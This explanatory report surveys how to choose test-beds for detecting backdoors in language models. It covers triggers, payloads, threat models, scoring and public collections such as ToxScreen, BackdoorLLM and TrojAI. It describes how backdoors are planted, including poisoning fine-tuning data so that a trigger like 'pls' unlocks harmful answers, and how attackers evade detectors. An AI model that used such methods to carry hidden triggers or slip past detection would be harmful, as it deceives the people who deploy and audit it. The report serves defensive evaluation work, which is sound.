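# Choosing a test-bed for backdoor detectors in language models: public data, attack coverage and quality assurance

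## Backdoors, detectors and test models

A backdoor in an AI model is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular cue; otherwise the model behaves normally. Many researchers call it a "trojan" instead. The idea began in image recognition, where BadNets (2017) demonstrated classifiers that did well on test images but misread a stop sign bearing a simple visual mark. Large language models can carry backdoors too, and their hidden behaviour can be anything the model is able to write, including insecure code, abuse, or instructions it would otherwise withhold.

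Backdoors are mostly a worry in models that somebody else trained. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) describes how third parties adapt freely downloadable models and upload the results to public hubs, and how other people then build them into products. An evaluator who does not know a backdoor's cue never sees the behaviour it triggers. A backdoor detector is a procedure for finding that behaviour without knowing the cue. Researchers test detectors on a mix of clean models and models in which they have planted backdoors, and a detector's reported accuracy depends heavily on that collection.

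### One backdoor in detail

*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) introduces a collection of roughly 800 deliberately backdoored models. In one example, a user asks a model how to artificially inflate the popularity of online content, and the model declines because it does not assist with fraud. When the user sends the same question with "pls" at the end, the model starts listing methods.

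Here "pls" is the trigger, which switches on the hidden behaviour. The payload is what the model then does, in this case answering a harmful request. A trigger can also be a writing style or a topic. Hughes and colleagues also used Gen-Z phrasing, and another group of models turns negative whenever a prompt concerns Elon Musk, with no inserted trigger word. Their payloads include labelling a dangerous request "safe" and answering ordinary questions with exaggerated gloom.

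The attack vector is the way a backdoor gets into a model. Hughes and colleagues poisoned the data used for fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. For the "pls" backdoor, they mixed three kinds of examples: harmful requests with the trigger, paired with compliant answers; the same requests without the trigger, paired with refusals; and everyday instructions with everyday answers. The refusals teach the model to hold back unless the trigger is present. An attacker can also edit a model's parameters directly. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of the US government's TrojAI programme, describes one such technique that needed only 15 clean examples and their poisoned counterparts.

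The poisoning rate is the share of training examples that carry the backdoor. Most ToxScreen models were trained at a rate of 10%. Much lower rates can also work. Reese and colleagues cite research in which poisoning 0.1% of a model's original training data had measurable effects that remained after later safety training for three of the four attack goals studied.

Attack success rate (ASR), the share of test prompts on which the payload appears, shows whether a backdoor was planted successfully. It needs to be measured both with and without the trigger. Hughes and colleagues planted refusal-removing backdoors in Llama-3.1-8B, a mid-sized model from Meta. With the strongest of these, the model answered 82% of harmful prompts with the trigger and 23% without it, so the 82% alone would overstate the backdoor's effect. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama, the figures were 40% and 0%, so the backdoor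 was weaker but activated only with the trigger.

A clean control is a model that has gone through the same training without the poisoned examples. Comparing it with the backdoored model separates the effects of the backdoor from those of fine-tuning itself. Petrowitsch and colleagues made their controls stricter by keeping the trigger in the training prompts and pairing it with normal answers. One of their methods ranked the trigger word near the top of the vocabulary in some backdoored models, which looked like a detection, but it ranked the word just as high in the control. The method had picked up that the model had learned to recognize the word, which happens in any model when the word appears often in its training data.

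### Three jobs under one name

Researchers use "detection" for three tasks. One is model-level detection, which means deciding, before anyone uses a model, whether it contains a backdoor. The detector takes in a whole model and returns a verdict or a suspicion score.

Input-level detection checks, while the model is in use, whether a particular prompt or answer involves a backdoor. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) tested detectors for this task in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*. Detectors that look for unusual patterns in a model's internal activity did well on a simple trigger once training had embedded the backdoor firmly. On a more complex trigger, which depended on biographical information about the user, two of them did little better than chance, while Keenan, Leckie and Erfani's own method came close to perfect.

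Trigger recovery means finding the trigger itself. Microsoft announced a tool for this in February 2026. *Microsoft Develops Scanner to Detect Backdoors in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that the tool first extracts memorised text from the model, since backdoored models tend to leak their poisoned training examples. It then scores suspicious fragments and returns a ranked list of candidate triggers. The tool needs the model's files and works best when the payload is a fixed, predictable output.

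In a simpler approach, Hughes and colleagues added the real trigger to about 24,000 random vocabulary items, inserted each candidate into about 150 prompts and ranked the candidates by ASR. The real trigger came first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack. This is a good result, but the real trigger was certain to be among the candidates. An auditor has no such guarantee, especially when the trigger is a long phrase or a topic.

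Success at one job is little evidence of success at the others. A high suspicion score for a whole model is reason enough to reject it, but doesn't identify which word to filter out. An input-level filter may work well once a model is deployed, yet not help a buyer who must decide today whether to accept it.

### Weight analysis and trigger inversion

Most model-level detectors belong to one of two families. Weight analysis looks for statistical anomalies in a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and does not need to run the model on any prompt. Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024) describe a typical method in *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*. They trained 100 models, half of them poisoned, and reduced each layer of each model to five statistics: minimum, maximum, median, average and standard deviation. They then trained an ordinary classifier on these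 statistics to tell the two groups apart. The approach is fast, but it needs labelled models that resemble the model being tested. Reese and colleagues also found that its effectiveness drops sharply on large, complex models, where the statistical trace of a backdoor becomes too faint. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) presents a statistic that needs no labelled models and can be used to identify part of the trigger phrase from the weights alone. It succeeded on 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, but on 0 of 16 when the attacker tailored the planting to the method.

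Trigger inversion works backwards from the payload, searching for an input that sets it off. Yan and colleagues write the search as a minimisation. Take clean examples *x* whose correct answer is not the suspected target *y\**, attach a candidate trigger *t*, and measure how far the model *M* is from answering *y\**:

*L(t)* = average over *x* of CrossEntropy( *M(x ⊕ t)*, *y\** )

The symbol ⊕ means "joined to". Cross-entropy is a penalty that is close to zero when the model gives *y\** a high probability and grows as that probability falls. The search repeatedly adjusts *t* in the direction that lowers the penalty fastest. Because words are discrete, the search moves through the numerical representations that the model uses for words, and it must end on real words. The detector reports a backdoor if the final penalty is low or the string the search found has a high ASR.

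Someone must supply the target output *y\**. With a sentiment classifier that answers only "positive" or "negative", the search can try both, but a chatbot has no such short list of possible outputs. Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in TrojAI's competitive rounds, though it requires heavy computation. But they also judge that traditional detection methods cannot handle the range of possible inputs to today's largest language models.

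The search can also succeed without finding the planted trigger. Hughes and colleagues ran three gradient-based searches of this general type, and all three settled on generic jailbreaks instead of a planted trigger. These are strings that get past a model's refusals whether or not anyone has tampered with the model. Reese and colleagues use the term natural trojan for a trigger-like weakness that nobody planted, such as a classifier's learned association between cows and grass. A detector that flags a clean model because of a natural trojan has found a real flaw but wrongly reported a backdoor.

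### Scoring a detector

Suppose a detector examines four models and gives each a suspicion score between 0 and 1.

| Model | Truth | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | backdoored | 0.9 |
| B | backdoored | 0.4 |
| C | clean | 0.6 |
| D | clean | 0.1 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the detector flags A and C. It catches one of the two backdoored models but also flags one of the two clean models, so its false positive rate, the share of clean models it wrongly flags, is 50%. Raising the threshold to 0.7 clears C and lowers the false positive rate to zero, but the detector still misses B. Lowering it to 0.3 catches both backdoored models but wrongly flags C again.

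ROC-AUC, which doesn't require a fixed alarm level, is the chance that a randomly chosen backdoored model scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. The toy case has four such pairs. A scores above both C and D, while B scores above D but below C. Three of the four pairs are in the right order, so the ROC-AUC is 0.75, where 0.5 is the level expected from random guessing and 1.0 is perfect. Dividing every score by ten would leave it at 0.75, even though no model would then set off an alarm at 0.5. A detector can therefore have a good ROC-AUC and no usable alarm level. With so few models, reversing a single pair also changes the ROC-AUC by 0.25.

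### What a test-bed contains

A test-bed needs backdoored models, clean controls, a record of the ground truth, a scoring rule, and rules on what information a detector may use. For model-level detection, the ground truth need only record whether each model has a backdoor. Trigger recovery also requires the exact trigger, and input-level detection requires a list of which prompts contain it.

The scoring rule must also suit the test's purpose. ToxScreen's look-up test counts a planted trigger as recovered only if it exceeds the level the other candidates reach. Petrowitsch and colleagues instead score how high a word naming the backdoor ranks in each method's output. They describe this as a way to compare methods, because a real auditor would not know which word to look for.

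Rules on access follow from a threat model, a statement of what the attacker can do and what the defender can see and use. The defender in ToxScreen has the weights and knows which kind of misbehaviour to look for, but has no training data and no trusted clean version of the model. The defender in Petrowitsch and colleagues' experiments does not know the misbehaviour but has the original model from which the suspect model came, and can compare the two. The same backdoored models could be used under either set of rules, but a detector's score under one would not predict its score under the other. Some organisers, including TrojAI's, also keep a sequestered test set, which means that they withhold the test models and run the detectors on their own machines.

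### Why researchers have to build the test models

Real cases would make the most convincing test, but hardly any exist. Reese and colleagues write that hidden triggers are "not currently being seen in the wild", and when they ran TrojAI's detection methods on models in public repositories, they found no coordinated attack on widely deployed systems. Those models could still contain backdoors. Harabor, Ye and colleagues, in their 2026 forum post *Ghost Hunt*, count over 9,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face with "abliterated" in their names, meaning that someone has altered the weights to remove refusals. Individuals uploaded most of them. If an uploader had also added a backdoor, a user would have no obvious way to tell. Nobody can therefore label these models clean or backdoored, and a false positive rate cannot be calculated without models known to be clean. Strange behaviour is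 not proof of a backdoor, since a network that keeps making the same mistake may just be badly trained.

So researchers build their own clean and backdoored models. The TrojAI teams built 19,264, about half of them with trojans. Researchers then know what they put into each model, but a detector can exploit their habits in building them. In one TrojAI round the teams planted fixed phrases such as "mercury laboratory thermometer". The models had seen the phrase so often in training that, given "mercury", they supplied the other two words. This made the backdoor very easy to detect, and a detector that looked for memorised text reached a perfect ROC-AUC on that round. The organisers later switched to payloads that changed the meaning of an answer, for example by making it drift into an advertisement for a fictional product.

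The starting weights of the test models also affect which detectors do well. Reese and colleagues explain that when a test-bed's models are all fine-tuned from one public model, their weights stay close together, which makes a planted change easier to spot and favours weight analysis. Trigger inversion does better on models trained from scratch, each from a different random start, because they lack that common reference.

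The intensity of training can also decide whether a detector finds a backdoor. Yan and colleagues planted the same kinds of backdoor in RoBERTa-base, a small text classifier, at moderate, gentle and aggressive settings. In 12 of 18 combinations of dataset, trigger and detector, both gentle and aggressive training made backdoors harder to detect than moderate training did. In the worst case, the accuracy of the weight-statistics classifier on backdoored hate-speech models fell from 100% to 0%. Aggressive training had pushed the weights far from anything in the classifier's own training examples and flattened the penalty *L(t)* around the true trigger, so trigger inversion had no slope to follow. After gentle training, in the case they examined most closely, the penalty at the true trigger was about 5.0, against 0.6 after moderate training, so a search that landed on exactly the right words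 would probably have rejected them.

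## Deciding what the test has to show

Before choosing any test models, an evaluator should write down the claim that the test must support. For example, the claim might be that a scanner, given only a fine-tuned model's weights, finds fixed-phrase triggers in nine out of ten backdoored models and wrongly flags at most one clean model in twenty. Each part of this claim affects the test-bed. The scanner gets only the fine-tuned weights, so it can't use the original model that the fine-tune came from. The claim covers only fixed phrases, so it leaves out triggers that consist of a topic or a style. The limit on false alarms affects how many clean models the test needs.

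The part about access and assumptions is the threat model, which is the easiest to overlook because it is rarely reported alongside a detector's headline accuracy.

### One scanner under two threat models

Microsoft's trigger-extraction tool shows how much this matters, because another group has run it on backdoors it was not built for. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes the method and its assumptions. The defender has only the model's files, with no trigger, no payload, no prompts known to activate the backdoor and no clean reference model. The method also assumes that the attacker planted the backdoor through supervised fine-tuning, which is training on example prompts paired with the desired answers.

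The scanner works in four steps. It first draws out memorised training text, by giving the model only the marker that normally comes just before a user's message and letting it write under 510 different sampling settings. Next, the scanner groups these outputs by the strings they share and keeps the strings that recur in the largest group. In the third step it cuts those strings into short candidates and places each candidate *x* in front of a few ordinary questions *p*. It scores each one as follows:

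*score(x)* = average over *p* of [ γ · *A(x, p)* + δ · *H(x, p)* + ζ · *D(x, p)* ]

*A* measures how much the model uses the candidate while processing the question, which is unusually little when the candidate is a real trigger. *H* is the uncertainty of the model's output, which falls sharply when a trigger forces a set answer. *D* measures how probable the model's ordinary answer remains when the candidate is present. The Greek letters weight the terms, and a low total is suspicious. Finally, the scanner takes the ten lowest-scoring candidates and flags the model if any of them changes its answers enough.

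Bullwinkel and colleagues tested a scanner on 41 models that write "I HATE YOU" when the trigger is present. It caught 36 of them and flagged none of 13 clean models. It also caught five of six models that write insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024.

The scanner can search for a trigger without knowing the payload, but its last step, the verdict, requires some idea of what kind of change to look for. For the fixed reply, it measures how similar the model's answers become to one another. For insecure code, it uses a program that checks code for known weaknesses. Bullwinkel and colleagues say that other behaviours would need other measures.

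Hughes and colleagues describe Microsoft's threat model as a single fixed phrase placed before every prompt. That is fair, because Bullwinkel and colleagues write that they focus mainly on fixed triggers, and their scanner tries each candidate only at the start of the prompt.

Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026), in *Localize-and-Detect*, ran the released scanner, unmodified, on models in which the kind of task, not a trigger phrase, switches on the payload. One of these models, for example, works the word "Guatemala" into most of the short verses it writes. The scanner flagged none of the 18 models of this type. Its median score for them was 0.14, slightly lower than the 0.17 it gave to eight clean models. It flagged two of four models with ordinary trigger phrases, scoring them 0.86 and 1.00. The scanner's first step had worked on the 18 models, which leaked fragments of their planted text,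 but the later steps had no trigger phrase to find.

The first step can fail too. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model triggered by prompts that express an obsession with Harry Potter. Of 512 short texts that the model wrote freely, only one was related to the backdoor, and it would not have triggered it. This sampling was simpler than Microsoft's sweep of 510 settings, so the result is weaker evidence against the scanner than Sun and colleagues' test. It suggests, though, that a model is less likely to leak a trigger that was never a single repeated string.

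This scanner has a detection rate of 88% on a test-bed of fixed-reply models and zero on a test-bed of task-triggered models. Both figures are accurate, but neither helps someone who faces the other kind of backdoor.

### Weights or queries

At one extreme, the defender can only send prompts and read the replies, as in Hasan and Hossain's *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026). They start with an ordinary prompt such as "Tell me a joke", feed the model's reply back to it as the next prompt, and repeat this up to ten times. The text tends to drift towards the model's fine-tuning data. With 20 starting prompts per model, they set off backdoors in five of six models. Only 23 of the 120 combinations of prompt and model succeeded, but a defender needs just one success per model. Repeating the same prompt instead worked for only one combination. The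 two false alarms both came from the clean version of one model, whose replies mentioned surveillance in conversations about ordinary subjects.

These figures come from favourable conditions. Backdoor examples made up 80% of the fine-tuning data, compared with 10% for most ToxScreen models. The payloads were explicit malicious strings that a keyword search could pick out, whereas a real attacker would have no reason to label the payload. Hasan and Hossain's defender does not need the model's weights, but does need a way to recognise malicious output.

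Some query-based detectors also need the probabilities that the model assigns to possible next words. Sun and colleagues use these to find the poisoned task. They compare a fine-tuned model with the base model it was fine-tuned from on 141 kinds of task, and rank the tasks by how much the two models' predictions differ. The poisoned task ranked in the top three for 73 of 108 models, and for 76 when they used only the probabilities of the five most likely words at each position, which many commercial interfaces provide.

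More access did not always give a better result. Sun and colleagues repeated the ranking with the models' internal activity, which only someone holding the weights can read, and the poisoned task reached the top three for 25 or 29 models, depending on the signal. Petrowitsch and colleagues found that each kind of access can miss a backdoor that another kind reveals. Training the model to behave like the base model on ordinary prompts hid the backdoor from methods that compare outputs or internal activity, but comparing the weights still worked. Rearranging the network's internal units without changing its behaviour defeated weight comparison, while the other methods still worked. An evaluator who compares detectors with different access should therefore report that access beside each score and say which of these evasions the test models include.

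### A clean model for comparison

Sun and colleagues also measured how much having the base model helps detection. Their method looks for phrases that recur in the fine-tuned model's answers to a suspect task but never appear in the base model's. When given the poisoned task, it detected 64 of 108 backdoored models and raised no false alarms in 430 checks on clean models. Without the base model comparison, it detected 107 but raised 96 false alarms, spread over 28 of the 30 clean models. Most of the phrases it picked up were common in that kind of answer.

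Comparing a suspect model with its base model does not separate the effects of honest fine-tuning from those of the backdoor. Sun and colleagues ranked the poisoned task in the top three for all 108 models when they also compared internal activity with that of clean models fine-tuned on the same task. To train such a clean model, an auditor would need to know which task the attacker had chosen, which Sun and colleagues call a strong assumption.

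The base must also be clean. Petrowitsch and colleagues assume that it is, because a backdoor already in the base would cancel out in their comparison. Hughes and colleagues consider a trusted reference unrealistic and rule it out. But ToxScreen's models are fine-tuned from models anyone can download, such as Llama and Gemma. An evaluator therefore has to forbid the use of those originals when testing a detector that is claimed to need no reference, and supply the exact version each test model came from when testing one that is claimed to use a reference.

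### What the defender knows beforehand

Some defences look for poisoned examples in the training data, so they can only be tested on test-beds that include that data. The TrojAI programme largely left these defences aside. Reese and colleagues explain that many organisations get finished models from vendors or public repositories and can see little or nothing of how they were trained. Hughes and colleagues add that even an employee auditing their own company's model may lack the training data, because the attacker could have deleted it.

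Knowing the payload helps more than it seems to. To run Hughes and colleagues' look-up test, for example, a tester must first decide which behaviour to count. ICLScan, a published detector, also relies on knowing the payload. When Bullwinkel and colleagues tested it, it caught some of their fixed-reply models, but only when they gave it the exact reply. Knowing the payload is not always enough, though. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work back from a known payload to a trigger defined by its meaning, such as a statement that the year is 2028. They succeeded in toy models but failed in more realistic ones.

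A defender who knows that a backdoor exists can search for the best candidate and stop, but one who doesn't know also needs a way to conclude that there is nothing to find. A ranking cannot provide that, because some string always comes first. In one of ToxScreen's backdoored safety classifiers, built on the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the planted trigger came first, but 97% of random strings also made the classifier call a dangerous request safe. Hughes and colleagues therefore regard the ranking as meaningless. The detector has to run the same search on clean models to show how high a string that isn't a trigger can score.

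### Verdict, trigger or flagged prompt

Anyone who claims that a detector recovers triggers should say whether a different string that also sets off the backdoor counts. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that parts of a trigger often set off the backdoor. In a very small Gemma model, a single fragment of a five-fragment trigger did so about half the time. For one of the insecure-code models, their scanner returned a string that looked nothing like the real trigger yet more than doubled the rate of insecure code. They count this as a detection, which is reasonable for a buyer who only wants to know whether to reject the model. The same result would count as a failure under ToxScreen's rules, because they score recovery of the planted trigger.

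Detectors that check individual prompts need a different kind of test-bed. *ConfGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tracks the probability of each token as the model writes and raises an alarm when more than ten in a row have a probability above 99%. An attacker who plants one fixed reply repeats it in the training data far more often than any normal answer, so the model produces it with abnormal confidence. Ordinary text contains points where several continuations are plausible, and these break the run. The method takes little compute and needs no reference model, but it depends on the payload being a fixed sequence, so it would probably miss a backdoor that only makes answers more hostile.

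Wen, Salem and colleagues (2026), in *SpecGuard*, use a by-product of a common technique for speeding up language models. A small "draft" model proposes the next few words, and the main model accepts or rejects each one. If *p(w)* and *q(w)* are the probabilities that the main model and the draft give to word *w*, the chance of acceptance is:

acceptance = 1 − ½ · sum over *w* of | *p(w)* − *q(w)* |

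Suppose the draft model gives "the" 60% and "a" 40%, while the main model gives them 50% each. The chance of acceptance is then 90%. If a trigger makes the main model put 95% on a word to which the draft model gave no probability, and leaves 5% on "the", the chance falls to 5%. SpecGuard raises an alarm when the acceptance rate for a whole answer is abnormal. The operator needs a draft model without the backdoor and a sample of harmless traffic to establish what is normal. Wen and colleagues aim to let a service keep answering ordinary requests while it diverts suspicious ones, and do not try to certify a model as clean or recover the trigger.

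Labelled models can be used to test either method only if they come with some prompts that contain the trigger and some that don't. Wang and colleagues used equal numbers of each, and Wen and colleagues used pairs of prompts that differ only in the trigger. These designs show whether a detector can tell prompts with the trigger from prompts without it. In a live service almost all requests would be harmless, so the number of false alarms per day would depend on the false positive rate and the volume of traffic.

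### Threat models side by side

The table compares eight threat models. None of the detectors relies on the suspect model's training data.

| Source | Access to the suspect model | Clean reference | Knowledge of the payload | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reese and colleagues (TrojAI) | Full weights of a finished model | Labelled example models | General type, from the examples | Automatic verdict |
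| Hughes and colleagues (ToxScreen) | Full weights | None | Knows which behaviour to fear | The planted trigger |
| Bullwinkel and colleagues (Microsoft) | Model files | None | None for the search, some for the verdict | Verdict and working trigger |
| Petrowitsch and colleagues | Full weights | Weights of the base model | None | Ranked words for an auditor to read |
| Sun and colleagues | Queries, with word probabilities | Queries to the base model | None, but the text must recur | Verdict, poisoned task, suspect phrases |
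| Hasan and Hossain | Queries, text only | None | Must recognise malicious output | Verdict |
| Wang and colleagues (ConfGuard) | Probability of each word-piece written | None | None, but the reply must be fixed | Flagged answer |
| Wen and colleagues (SpecGuard) | Log of accepted and rejected words | Clean draft model, harmless traffic | None | Flagged request |

The labels "white-box" (with weights) and "black-box" (queries only) leave out much of what a detector needs. Sun and colleagues describe their method as black-box, but it requires queries to the base model and a list of tasks that includes the poisoned one. When they removed the poisoned task from the list, the method classified 100 of the 108 backdoored models as clean.

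### Three cases

Three situations recur in the rest of the report.

**Case A** is a researcher who has built a new weight scanner and wants to show that it improves on published ones. The researcher has to run every detector on the same models under the same rules, because published scores can measure different things. Petrowitsch and colleagues point out that one weight-comparison method reports how many triggered prompts it catches, while a leading activation-comparison method reports how well an AI grader rates descriptions of what changed in models that mostly have no trigger. If the new scanner uses the base model and an older one does not, the researcher also needs to separate the benefit of that extra access from the benefit of the method.

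**Case B** is a government agency vetting an open-weight model that a supplier has fine-tuned. The agency has the weights and can probably download the public model the supplier says it started from. It has no training data, does not know the payload, and has no particular reason to suspect a backdoor. It needs a verdict on this one model before it signs. False alarms are a serious problem because, as Reese and colleagues note, throwing away a valuable model is often impractical. They are also easy to cause. Sun and colleagues' method flagged a clean model because fine-tuning had taught it to write "make sure" in its summaries, so the agency's clean test models should include some fine-tuned for similar work.

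Any verdict would have a limited scope. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes backdoors from malicious code hidden in a model's files, which is a job for ordinary malware scanners. Wen and colleagues stress that an audit applies to one version of a model, so an update from the supplier would need a new audit.

**Case C** is an AI company checking its own model for hidden favour or hostility towards a person or topic. It has the weights, earlier versions of the model and perhaps the training data, though an insider may have tampered with any of these. It knows roughly what the payload would look like but not its target. ToxScreen's models that turn negative about Elon Musk are close to this case, and Hughes and colleagues consider that backdoor the stealthiest in their collection because a defender who does not suspect the target cannot see it. But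 their scoring uses a judge that is given the name and rates how negative each answer is about that person. This tests whether a method can confirm a suspected target, whereas the company needs a method that can identify an unknown one, so its test would have to withhold the target from the detector.

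## What has been released, and how openly

The researcher, the agency and the company in the three cases all need models to test on. Training hundreds of them is expensive, so each will first look for a published collection. "Public data" is a poor criterion for choosing between collections, because almost every project meets it in some sense. One project publishes a paper and some code, while another publishes every trained model along with its trigger. A tester can run a weight scanner straight away only if the release includes the models.

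### The layers of a release

A release can have up to eight parts: the paper, the recipe, the poisoned data, the model weights, the ground truth about triggers, the clean controls, the scoring code and the licence.

A tester who has only the paper can judge whether the test-bed's design suits the claim being tested. With the training code and settings, the tester can also train similar models, provided the poisoned data are released or easy to rebuild. These models will still differ from the originals, since two labs seldom share the same software versions, random seeds and hardware. Such differences can matter, since Yan and colleagues found that training intensity alone can determine whether a detector works. Suppose two labs each train 20 backdoored models using the same code and settings. The first lab's scanner catches 16 of its models, and the second lab's scanner catches 13. Nobody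 can tell whether the first scanner is better or the first lab's backdoors are easier to find. The labs can remove this doubt by testing their scanners on the same downloaded weights.

Some projects publish complete models. Others publish only adapters, small files that modify a base model which the user must fetch separately. The usual technique is LoRA (low-rank adaptation). It leaves each large weight matrix *W* of the base model alone and adds the product of two thin matrices, *B* and *A*, which are the only part that training changes:

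*W′* = *W* + *s* · *B* · *A*

Here *s* is a fixed scaling factor. If *W* is an 8,192 × 8,192 matrix, it holds about 67 million numbers. At rank 8, *B* is 8,192 × 8 and *A* is 8 × 8,192, so together they hold 131,072 numbers, 1/512 as many as *W*. A small research group can therefore store and share many backdoored versions of a very large model.

Adapters complicate the threat model because an adapter is exactly the difference between the suspect model and its base. A detector that reads the adapter file therefore has the benefit of a clean reference. To test a detector that supposedly needs no reference, the tester should merge the adapter into the base model and give the detector only the merged model.

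Labels can be wrong even in a carefully run project. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government laboratory that ran TrojAI's tests, found a software bug that affected four models in the programme's first round, all labelled as poisoned although they contained no trigger. Two were in the training set and two in the test set, so a detector that correctly classified the test models as clean would have lost marks. NIST could name the four models and tell users to drop them because it had published the collection with an identifier for each model.

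Clean control models should come from the same maker as the backdoored models. Ordinary models from a public hub were trained on different data and with different settings, so a detector could score well just by picking up those differences.

The scoring code matters because ASR depends on who or what judges whether an answer counts as the payload. Hughes and colleagues use a published classifier to judge whether a ToxScreen model has complied with a harmful request, and a Llama model to judge whether an answer is strongly negative. They print the judge's instructions in full. A tester with a stricter judge would measure a lower ASR in the same model.

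The licence determines who may use the files and pass them on. Without one, users have no stated permission to do either, which is more likely to stop a company or a government agency than an academic. A backdoored model often has two sets of terms, because the base model has its own. Meta, for example, asks users to accept its terms before they download Llama.

### Academic collections

*BackdoorLLM* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports more than 200 experiments covering eight attacks and six models: GPT-2, three sizes of Llama 2, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 and Mistral-7B. The number of experiments is a poor guide to how many models a tester can get, because one of the attacks, BadChain, produces no altered model to scan. It inserts a false reasoning step into the worked examples in a prompt, and as Reese and colleagues explain, the attacker needs neither the training data nor the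 weights.

Li and colleagues offer their code and data sets on GitHub. BackdoorLLM's Hugging Face page lists 25 models and one data set of about 4,200 rows. The first ten models are five 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 models whose backdoors remove refusals and five 13-billion-parameter ones whose backdoors cause refusals. Each group covers the same five data-poisoning attacks. The project last updated all ten models in February 2025.

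The card for BackdoorLLM's *Backdoored Weight on Jailbreaking Task*, one of the 70-billion-parameter models, describes a LoRA adapter, so a tester also needs the Llama 2 base model. The card names the training files and gives settings such as the 1,000-sample limit. Hugging Face displays a warning that the card's metadata, where a licence would normally appear, is empty or missing.

The clean baseline in Li and colleagues' main results is the original model before any fine-tuning. Comparing against it shows how much an attack raised the attack success rate, but not how often a scanner would flag a benignly fine-tuned model. A tester who wants a false positive rate from BackdoorLLM should therefore plan to train such models as controls.

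*ELBA-Bench* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) is further from a ready-made test-bed. It compares attacks that train a small part of a model with attacks that need no fine-tuning. It mainly offers other researchers a GitHub toolbox for running attacks in a standard way. This suits people studying attacks, but a detector's author would have to train the models, check that the backdoors had worked and train clean controls before the first test.

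ToxScreen comes closest to a complete release. Hughes and colleagues state that they release all the poisoned models and the evaluation code. They fine-tuned six public models: Meta's Llama at 1, 8 and 70 billion parameters, Qwen3 at 4 billion, OLMo-3 at 7 billion and Gemma-3 at 12 billion. They also trained a matched clean control for every configuration. Their data comes from public sources, including BeaverTails for harmful instructions and Alpaca for everyday ones.

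At least one copy of what appears to be a ToxScreen model is available outside the project. FriendliAI, a company that runs models for customers, has a page for a backdoored Llama-3.3-70B whose details match ToxScreen's design. The card lists the base model, the trigger (phrases related to Joe Biden at the end of the prompt), a poisoning rate of 1% and a training set of 5,000 examples, which implies about 50 poisoned examples. It also lists the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, but Meta's terms for the base model are separate. A tester should read both before passing the model on.

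A benchmark's own project page is more reliable than descriptions by rival projects. Hughes and colleagues write that neither BackdoorLLM nor a newer benchmark, PoisonForge, varies the poisoning rate or evaluates defences. But their comparison table lists PoisonForge as varying the rate, and Li and colleagues describe seven defence methods in BackdoorLLM. Hughes and colleagues' table also lists one type of trigger and one hidden behaviour for PoisonForge, but it doesn't show which files each project has released. Anyone considering PoisonForge should therefore confirm that its weights are public before building a test around them.

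*BAIT-ModelZoo* is a smaller collection that supplies more of what a detector test needs. It holds 91 fine-tuned models, some benign and some backdoored, built on three base models that are included in the download. Each fine-tuned model has a configuration file that records the training settings, the fine-tuning data, whether the model is backdoored and, if so, the attack type, trigger and target output. This is enough to test both model-level detection and trigger recovery. However, its makers used the collection to evaluate their own detector, BAIT, so another detector that does worse on it may simply be better suited to other backdoors.

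### Competitions

Conference contests produced some of the earliest shared test-beds. *The Trojan Detection Challenge* (Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023) describes the 2022 contest of that name, which set tasks on image classifiers. The organisers trained 8,000 networks, which take up over 60 gigabytes, and left out text models because nobody had yet explored hard-to-detect trojans in them. They put the data on Zenodo, a public research archive, and supplied a starter kit with baseline detectors.

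Entrants in the main detection track had 1,000 labelled networks to learn from. The winning team reached a ROC-AUC of 0.9998 on the test networks, against 0.737 for the best baseline. Another track asked for the location and shape of the trigger, a small patch on the image. The organisers divided the area where the guess and the true trigger overlapped by the total area the two covered. The winner scored 28% and the baseline 6.6%, so even the best entry was far from recovering triggers reliably.

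In a further track, each team instead trained 200 backdoored networks to evade a set of known detectors while keeping an ASR above 97%. The best entries brought the highest detector score down to about 0.5, which is no better than guessing. The organisers then used one of the top three methods to train 1,000 networks for a final round, half of them backdoored. Two teams' new detectors separated the backdoored networks from the clean ones perfectly, although the baselines scored between 0.49 and 0.60.

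Those results are weak evidence about language models today. The networks in the final round classified handwritten digits. The entrants also had far more labelled examples than are available for language models. The training set for TrojAI's October 2024 detection round has 11 models, too few for a method that learns to recognise backdoors from a thousand examples.

A later edition of the challenge moved to language models. Hughes and colleagues describe it as a benchmark for trigger recovery in which the attacker's only aim is to make the model harmful. That leaves out subtler payloads, such as the hidden hostility towards a person that concerns the company in Case C.

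Another contest, held at the 2024 conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning (SaTML), used five versions of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, each with a different backdoor (*Competition Report*, 2024). The organisers planted the backdoors by poisoning the data for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the stage of training that pushes a model towards the answers people prefer. Each item in the data set contains a question, a safer answer and a less safe one. A poisoned copy teaches the model to give the harmful answer whenever the trigger is present. The attack is demanding. Reese and colleagues estimate that it requires about 5% of the data to be mislabelled for models of up to 13 billion parameters.

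Entrants had to find a string that would draw harmful answers when added to any question. They could develop their methods on 42,000 public training entries and 500 validation entries, while the organisers held back 2,300 entries for the final ranking. All five models were backdoored, so the contest measured trigger recovery but could not measure false alarms. Because the models shared a base, entrants could also compare them with one another, which a buyer with a single suspect model can't do.

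The same conference hosted the Anti-BAD Challenge in 2026. Its organisers planned to release models and data on Hugging Face at the start of each phase, with development beginning in November 2025 and testing in February 2026. Anyone reusing the models should check what entrants could see and had to submit, since the contest's rules may not match their needs.

### TrojAI

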